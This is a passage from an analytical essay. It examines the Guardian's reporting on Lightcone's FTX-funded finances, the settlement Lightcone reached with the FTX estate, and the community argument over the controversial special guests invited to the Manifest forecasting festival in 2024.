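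The description of Manifund as a prediction market run by Manifold is harder to excuse because, as Quillette points out, a glance at Manifund's homepage would have shown that it gives out grants. Austin Chen of Manifold started Manifund, but the two are independent. Like the point about the registered agent, this mistake has no bearing on whether FTX money paid for the hotel. Such mistakes mainly suggest that the reporters were working quickly on an unfamiliar subject.

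The last dispute is whether the *Guardian* asked for comment. Wilson and Winston wrote that Habryka hadn't responded to a request, and Habryka said he received no email. Both could be true if the email got lost. One EA Forum commenter thought this mattered a good deal, because if the reporters never wrote, they had printed a serious allegation without giving its target a chance to answer. But the commenter said that if they had written and heard nothing, they would have had no reason to suspect a problem, since people in the middle of a lawsuit often decline to comment.

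According to Quillette, many people on Twitter immediately pointed out the errors to the reporters, their editor and the newspaper, but the *Guardian* took nearly two days to make "the necessary corrections". That would be about 18 June. Quillette doesn't say which of the five points the corrections covered. The corrected article included Habryka's denial that FTX money had bought the venue. By one reader's count, the denial was in the tenth paragraph and his evidence was in the fiftieth. On 19 June, Keenan still reported the allegation about the purchase, attributing it to the trustees and adding that Lightcone rejected it.

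The same EA Forum commenter made the best defence of the *Guardian*'s reporting on the money, comparing the article with the complaint and finding that they broadly matched. The commenter argued that a newspaper may report what a serious law firm alleges in a case of public importance without first auditing the defendant's books. Readers can see that the estate wants $5 million and will take its claims with some caution. The estate had strategic reasons to connect FTX money with the hotel, but Lightcone also had reasons to deny the connection.

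Another commenter replied that the article was careful in places but that its headline presented the allegation as fact. This is right only in that "Its $5m" implies the estate was entitled to the money, which no court had decided. The headline doesn't mention the hotel, and Habryka accepts that FTX funded Lightcone. The reply is stronger on the rest of the article, which included no warning that bankruptcy complaints can be wrong and left the evidence against this one until very late. The first commenter agreed that the article had significant problems overall and was defending only its account of the hotel's finances.

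### The settlement

The estate said it had written to CFAR repeatedly in 2023 and got an answer only after asking the court in October to order the release of information. Habryka admits to ignoring some of the letters. He spent months interviewing bankruptcy lawyers. He recalls that they all advised waiting, because it wasn't yet clear that the estate could settle, and the estate would use anything he told it against him. He later thought following this advice was "kind of a mistake".

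Some people on the EA Forum thought Lightcone should have given the money back. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several EA organisations, had agreed to pay the estate as much as it received from FTX in 2022. Habryka replied that Lightcone had nothing left to return and was in the red until about the third quarter of 2023. He had asked Lightcone's two biggest funders for money to repay FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder in effective altruism, declined, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave barely enough to cover existing bills.

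Before the lawsuit, Lightcone had offered about $700,000, apparently out of about $900,000 in assets and cash. The estate rejected this without a counter-offer. A commenter calculated that the offer came to 17.5 cents on the dollar and asked whether accepting it would also have released CFAR and the company that owned the hotel. If so, Lightcone's own lack of money was a weak argument for such a low figure. Habryka wouldn't answer because he feared losing legal privilege.

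They also disagreed about whether the law is fair. Habryka thinks it is too hard on charities and would extend a 1998 act that shields some donations by individuals to cover gifts from companies and foundations. The commenter pointed out that the act gives no protection when the donor meant to defraud creditors, so the change wouldn't have helped here. The commenter also thought that any reform should leave something for the victims, since a charity has had some benefit from the money while FTX's customers got nothing. A generous exemption might also encourage the owners of a failing company to give away whatever was left.

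PacerMonitor's copy of the docket runs to 2 July 2024, and its last entry is a 21 June agreement to give the defendants more time to respond. Lightcone Infrastructure is therefore the only source for the settlement terms. In its fundraising appeal late that year, Lightcone said the case was over and that it had paid the estate $1.7 million, nearly two and a half times its first offer. It described this as around half of what FTX had given it, though it was closer to 44% of the $3.9 million. Legal fees came to another 15%, or roughly $600,000.

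Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Corporation, the fund's parent, provided the $1.7 million, mostly as an advance. Tallinn, the fund's main donor, expected to pay only half of any future grants the fund's advisers recommended for Lightcone, until the withheld half totaled $1.29 million. Lightcone would need about $2.6 million in recommendations before its funding returned to normal. This arrangement explains the fund's reduced matching offer in the 2025 appeal.

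The settlement did not require a court to decide where the FTX money went, because bankruptcy judges review whether a settlement is reasonable for the creditors without holding a trial on the facts. Lightcone also had good reasons to pay even if its account was entirely accurate, since the estate could demand the grants back whether Lightcone had spent them on a hotel or a website. The payment strongly suggests that Lightcone took the risk of losing seriously, but it is no evidence that FTX's grants bought Lighthaven.

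## The dispute over Manifest's invited speakers

Wilson and Winston also objected in the *Guardian* to several of the 57 special guests Manifest had advertised for June 2024, using labels such as "eugenicist" and "misogynistic". The argument soon moved to the EA Forum, where two posts about the festival drew almost 600 comments. Many of the commenters knew the organisers, and some of the sharpest critics of the guest list also thought the *Guardian*'s article was flawed.

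Two terms came up repeatedly in the dispute. Human biodiversity (HBD) is some people's name for the view that human groups differ genetically in traits such as intelligence. Critics call this view scientific racism. Eugenics means trying to improve the genes of later generations. The word covers the forced sterilisations of the twentieth century and, as some philosophers use it, parents choosing among their own embryos.

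### The guests and the objections to them

Richard Hanania, a political writer with a mostly right-leaning audience, drew the most criticism. In August 2023 *HuffPost* reported that he had written white-nationalist commentary under a pseudonym in the early 2010s. Hanania replied that those posts "encouraged racism, misogyny, misanthropy, trolling, and overall bad faith", and that he no longer held such views. Quillette's writer thought Hanania's beliefs were now close to mainstream liberalism. David Mathers, a commenter on the EA Forum, gave the apology less weight because it came only after Hanania had been caught.

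A speaker withdrew from the first Manifest over Hanania's invitation. In Manifold's *In response to a Manifest conference speaker withdrawing* (2023), Austin Chen gave three reasons for having him. Hanania had promoted prediction markets and run a forecasting tournament with Manifold. He had also denounced his past views, and Chen believed in second chances. Lastly, Manifold's website hosts markets that its staff dislike, and Chen thought its conference should follow the same principle. This third reason is the weakest, because anyone can open a market on Manifold, whereas Chen picked Hanania himself and put his name on the poster. According to Nathan Young, an EA Forum commenter, the organisers dropped Hanania as a speaker later that year after some discussion. In 2024 Hanania was a special guest but gave no talk.

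The philosopher Jonathan Anomaly spoke about screening embryos for genetic traits. The *Guardian* called him a eugenicist, and he has written a paper called "Defending Eugenics". Quillette's writer objected that many readers would take the label to mean "Nazi", while Anomaly means voluntary choices, such as picking a spouse or an embryo with one's children's traits in mind. Anomaly chose the word "eugenics" himself, but a reader who sees it without an explanation will probably imagine something much worse than he defends.

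The case against Razib Khan, who writes about genetics, was that he had published articles in the right-wing *Taki's Magazine* and written one letter to VDare, a white-nationalist site. That is some evidence of whom he was willing to associate with, but little evidence of what he thinks.

Brian Chau ran a group that campaigns for faster AI development. The *Guardian* relied on an earlier article that accused him of making false and racist claims. The best known was that George Floyd was a "domestic abuser". Floyd was in fact convicted of aggravated robbery with a deadly weapon. *Quillette* said the distinction hardly mattered. It affects whether Chau's claim was true, but getting one man's criminal record wrong is weak evidence of racism.

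The *Guardian* called Robin Hanson misogynistic. Quillette's writer responded by listing Hanson's intellectual achievements, which doesn't rebut the charge, since brilliant people can be misogynists. Still, even the pseudonymous attendee whose review is described below thought the label a bit unfair.

A commenter whose team had worked on Lighthaven counted the physicist Steve Hsu among the guests who seemed genuinely curious and whose interests were bound to get them into trouble. Hanania struck the same commenter as provocative for the sake of it.

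Simone and Malcolm Collins, who encourage people to have more children, drew objections before the festival began. One critic listed the titles of their recent videos, including "Feminists won the culture war but lost at life", and asked what the organisers saw in them. Saul Munn replied that he had spent a minute or two on the couple's work and relied on his fellow organisers' opinion of it. He had found them friendly, and their 2023 panel was among the festival's highest rated. These are reasonable grounds for choosing entertaining speakers, but they wouldn't reveal the sort of problem the critic had in mind.

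### An attendee's review

Neither of the *Guardian*'s reporters attended Manifest, according to Chen. A pseudonymous visitor who did attend soon posted an account on the EA Forum, *My experience at the recently controversial conference/festival on prediction markets* (2024). The visitor went to LessOnline, Summer Camp and Manifest, found people extremely friendly and had "more interesting conversations than I can count". The visitor would probably go again, especially if the organisers toned down the guest list.

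The complaint was that controversial guests had attracted people who came mainly for the controversy. According to the reviewer, these people would test a new acquaintance before talking about race, by mentioning an interest in "demographics" or using a slur and watching the reaction. Newcomers who stayed calm and had some social skills were welcome to join in.

Other attendees support parts of this. A volunteer who posts as huw said he saw much of the same behaviour and would have stayed away if he had known that scientific racism was an acceptable topic. Another commenter cheerfully admitted to starting HBD conversations at LessOnline, though without the preliminary testing. Habryka said he heard no slurs. All of these accounts could be accurate, since several hundred people were spread across a campus with many separate spaces.

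The reviewer put eight special guests of LessOnline and Manifest under a "eugenics/HBD label". These eight could make up at most 14% of Manifest's list of 57, since some may have been guests only of LessOnline. The true share also depends on whom one counts. The label was the reviewer's own, and the reviewer didn't list the eight or give criteria for including them. The reviewer, who disclaimed any expertise, thought there might be more.

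Session sign-ups are another measure of the subject's prominence. A commenter called Jason found four Saturday sessions by guests he considered controversial, with 57, 60, 86 and 76 sign-ups, and each ranked first or second in its time slot. Habryka pointed out that these 279 sign-ups were only about 4% of the roughly 7,000 for the whole of Manifest. Jason replied that the 7,000 included dinners and parties. His own count also covered only one day, and one attendee had avoided signing up for such sessions because the lists were public. Controversial guests seem to have been popular but a small part of a large programme.

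### Chen's reply

In *Why so many “racists” at Manifest?*, Chen (2024) took responsibility for the guest list. He had invited about 40 of the roughly 60 special guests, and asked people to direct any anger at him rather than at his colleagues or Lighthaven. He looked for guests who were notable, had something interesting to share, would enjoy Manifest and would interest the people there. He stood behind every invitation, though he found some of Hanania's tweets "quite distasteful" and wouldn't have invited him based on those alone.

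Chen also explained the other invitations. Anomaly had impressed him with a talk on embryo screening. He wanted Chau to debate Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that wants to halt AI development. Manifold's co-founder Stephen Grugett had invited Hsu and Khan, whose work Chen knew less well.

A couple of months before the festival, the organisers worried that they had invited too many controversial people. Chen feared an evaporative effect, in which a high proportion of provocative guests keeps reasonable people away, raising the proportion further. He tried to correct this by inviting people who were "warm, kind and gracious", such as the AI researcher Katja Grace, and later thought he could have done more. In the comments he conceded that Manifest might already be "a bit beyond the line".

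The organisers had two people attendees could contact about problems, full-time guards at the entrance and a short list of people banned for past misconduct. Chen said they would have expelled anyone who made others feel unsafe. One attendee replied that a person hurt by a bigoted remark might not go to a contact chosen by the people who had invited the controversial guests, and suggested an anonymous form. Chen thought that might make sense.

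He also had the feedback forms, which showed an average score of 9.0 out of 10 when people were asked whether they would recommend Manifest to a friend. Of 234 respondents, 15 named other people, "edgy" people or the demographic mix as the worst thing about the weekend. This suggests that the problem didn't spoil the festival for most of those who came. But the form asked only for the worst thing, and one attendee who had heard remarks "far beyond the pale" didn't recall mentioning them on it. Like LessOnline's survey, the form missed anyone who had stayed away.

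### The pronouns essay and the tweet

Peter Wildeford, a professional forecaster who runs an AI think tank, was among those who stayed away. He wrote under Chen's post that he would normally be very keen on Manifest, but that he wanted to talk about forecasting and didn't want to help "balance out" people like Hanania.

In his first version, Wildeford relied on Hanania's 2022 essay "Why Do I Hate Pronouns More Than Genocide?" to describe him as someone who thinks that using they/them pronouns is worse than committing genocide. Other commenters read the essay and found a different argument from the one its title suggests. Hanania asks why people get more upset about small offences close to home than about terrible things far away, and calls his own reaction to a pronoun badge "deranged". Wildeford crossed out the example and apologised for misunderstanding the essay, but he still thought Hanania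 was a provocateur and didn't want him in any community of his.

The tweet's meaning is harder to settle. In 2023 prosecutors charged Daniel Penny, a white man, over the death of Jordan Neely, a homeless Black man, on the New York subway. (A jury later acquitted Penny.) Hanania tweeted in response that "these people are animals", whether they harassed people in subways or walked around in suits. Wildeford and others took this to be about Black people. When a commenter asked him, Hanania replied that he meant "criminals and those who are apologists for crimes", that he had tweeted in anger, and that he knew how it looked.

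His explanation fits the words, since the man in the subway would be the criminal and the man in the suit the official excusing him. Mathers wasn't persuaded. He thought the two men had nothing in common except being Black, and that Hanania's history made the racist reading more likely. Young was fairly sure at first that the tweet was racist. He became less sure after several people told him they had read it differently, but he thought Hanania should at least delete it. Hanania was calling people animals on either reading, and one commenter thought that was bad enough.

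Wildeford also objected to Hanania's view that reducing crime would require more surveillance of Black people. A defender agreed that Hanania had said roughly this, but read it as a claim about which policies would work and whether voters would accept them. The two disagreed mainly about whether someone can say such a thing and still be a welcome guest.

### Invitations and endorsements

Several critics would have let Hanania buy a ticket like anyone else, but they objected to the privileges given to special guests. Special guests were listed on the website, had a badge in a different colour and were invited to a Saturday dinner. Many also got a free ticket, worth about $500, and the organisers helped 10 to 15 with travel or housing. One right-leaning commenter said that "excluding" thinkers like Hanania would make him and his friends extremely uncomfortable. Jason replied that declining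 to recruit and advertise someone doesn't exclude them, since a festival does this to almost everyone in the world.

That seems right, and it narrows the question a lot. If Hanania had come on an ordinary ticket, few people at Manifest would have lost the chance to argue with him, but he would have lost the organisers' recommendation. Chen could still reply that some of these guests wouldn't have come without an invitation, which is presumably why festivals have special guests.

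The writer Tracing Woodgrains, also a special guest in 2024, defended Hanania's invitation on its merits. He agreed that Hanania says insensitive and offensive things about race, but said that Hanania had publicly championed prediction markets and used his standing with right-wing readers to tell them where they were wrong and to argue for causes such as animal welfare. Woodgrains had discussed his sexuality and leaving Mormonism on Hanania's podcast. He said he would rather do without Wildeford if Wildeford would come only if Hanania didn't.

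Rubi Hudson, who works on prediction science, thought Chen's plan to balance the list misunderstood the problem. Hudson said people were worried about how many racists there were, and adding kind guests didn't reduce that number. They also worried that going to a festival with such people would look like support for them. Chen asked whether society would be better off if everyone treated attendance as support. Hudson said it depended on how abhorrent the views were and on the kind of event. In Hudson's view, attending the same academic conference as someone implies little, but Manifest was a festival where people came to enjoy one another's company. Chen had made that argument harder to answer by comparing Manifest to a scaled-up house party.

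Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had attended LessOnline but not Manifest, opposed any attempt to police organisers' guest lists. He argued that taboos tend to grow, because calling an opponent's view taboo is an easy way to win an argument, and that a community which selects for people who respect every taboo will lose its most original thinkers. Another commenter asked why so many people connected racism with seeking the truth. Ngo answered that good scientists test all sorts of conventional wisdom and can get into trouble whether or not it turns out to be true. This is a good argument for letting people ask awkward questions, but it helps less in choosing 57 guests, because any list leaves out nearly all original thinkers, and Chen could have looked for others who were just as original and less likely to put people off.

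Ben Millwood, another commenter, tried to specify more precisely which controversial views were a problem. He had no objection to controversy about quantum mechanics or nuclear power, but said racism is different because it is a belief about some of the people in the room and threatens their standing in the conversation. A critic replied that almost any belief will put somebody off, and that an opponent of nuclear power might refuse to share a stage with a supporter. That's true, but a disagreement about nuclear power doesn't subject anyone to a weekend of people discussing whether he is less intelligent than they are.

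### Who stays away

Others shared Wildeford's and huw's concerns. Hudson was hesitant about attending again if the guest list was similar, and thought that "by the time you've lost Peter Wildeford you've gone too far". Isa, a Black attendee, almost stayed away because of Hanania, and at the festival walked past someone asking Hanania why minorities "perform so poorly in so many domains". Isa pointed out that the civil rights law Hanania criticises was the reason Isa had basic rights. Isa also found many of the edgy people very nice and had a good time overall, but thought plenty of reasonable people would have felt worse.

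Chen guessed that EA as a whole was far more likely to lose talented people because of left-leaning views than because of guests like Manifest's, and a former organiser of an EA conference had heard from many conservatives who felt unwelcome at EA events. Nobody has counted the people lost for either reason. The critics' examples are more specific, though, because they include people who work on forecasting and gave Manifest's guests as their reason for staying away.

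One defender of the festival accepted that an open event can attract a disproportionate number of people who are unwelcome elsewhere. He quoted Scott Alexander, a regular guest, who wrote that a utopia founded on a promise never to hunt witches would fill up with "three principled civil libertarians and seven zillion witches". Chen had worried about a similar evaporative effect in the spring.

### Whether EA should keep its distance

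The pseudonymous reviewer wanted more separation between EA and the rationalists, and thought EA should demand that rationalists stop giving a platform to people with extreme views. A rationalist replied that he was open to a trade but didn't see what right EA had to demand anything.

Chen said that Manifest was mostly not an EA event. He guessed that 15 to 25% of attendees would call themselves effective altruists, and no EA funder had sponsored the festival. But all three main organisers were proudly EA, and Manifold had received $1 million through a grant programme of FTX's charitable fund. Habryka didn't consider Manifest a rationalist event. When a commenter pointed out that the festivals' websites promoted one another, he accepted that outsiders could easily be confused. Manifest's own 2024 page had listed LessOnline, Summer Camp and the festival in a single calendar.

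Lightcone had limited control over whom Manifest invited. Habryka said he had argued with Chen for a year or two about excluding some people more clearly, but that Manifest, as a paying client, had insisted on controlling who attended. Lightcone chose the guests for LessOnline, so that defence doesn't apply there.

This was a practical question for people who introduce newcomers to EA. One, who works with the movement's New York group, said she would be more reluctant to send people to Manifold, because a bad first experience can drive someone away for good. A nonbinary commenter replied that they would be upset to learn that a friend was protecting them from other people's ideas. Another commenter thought posts on the EA Forum had caused much of the damage, and that perhaps a tenth as many effective altruists would have known about Hanania's attendance without them. This is plausible, although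 the *Guardian* had already reported his attendance by then.

### Later festivals

Chen said that if there was another Manifest, he expected the organisers to try much harder to bring in the kindest people they knew. There was another, and Manifest's 2025 website lists David Chee as head organiser and Chen as an adviser.

The guest list changed too. In 2024 Chen had felt the need to explain seven of the 57 guests (12%) by name: Hanania, the two Collinses, Anomaly, Chau, Hsu and Khan. Only Hanania and Hsu are among the 51 people on the 2025 list (about 4%), and both appear in the less prominent group without photographs. The criticism therefore didn't lead the organisers to drop Hanania. The other five may have been busy, or the organisers may have wanted different guests. This comparison doesn't depend on anyone's definition of HBD, but it doesn't show whether the new guests were controversial.

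In April 2026 the organisers promised "well-curated attendees" and "clear community guidelines", and asked for help finding "the most stellar, thoughtful, kind humans you know". Two years earlier, Chen had been proud that Manifest was open by default and didn't screen people the way EA's conferences do. The new wording suggests more care over who comes, but the announcement didn't specify the guidelines, and anyone could still buy a ticket. When WIRED's reporter attended that June, the main topic was sports betting.
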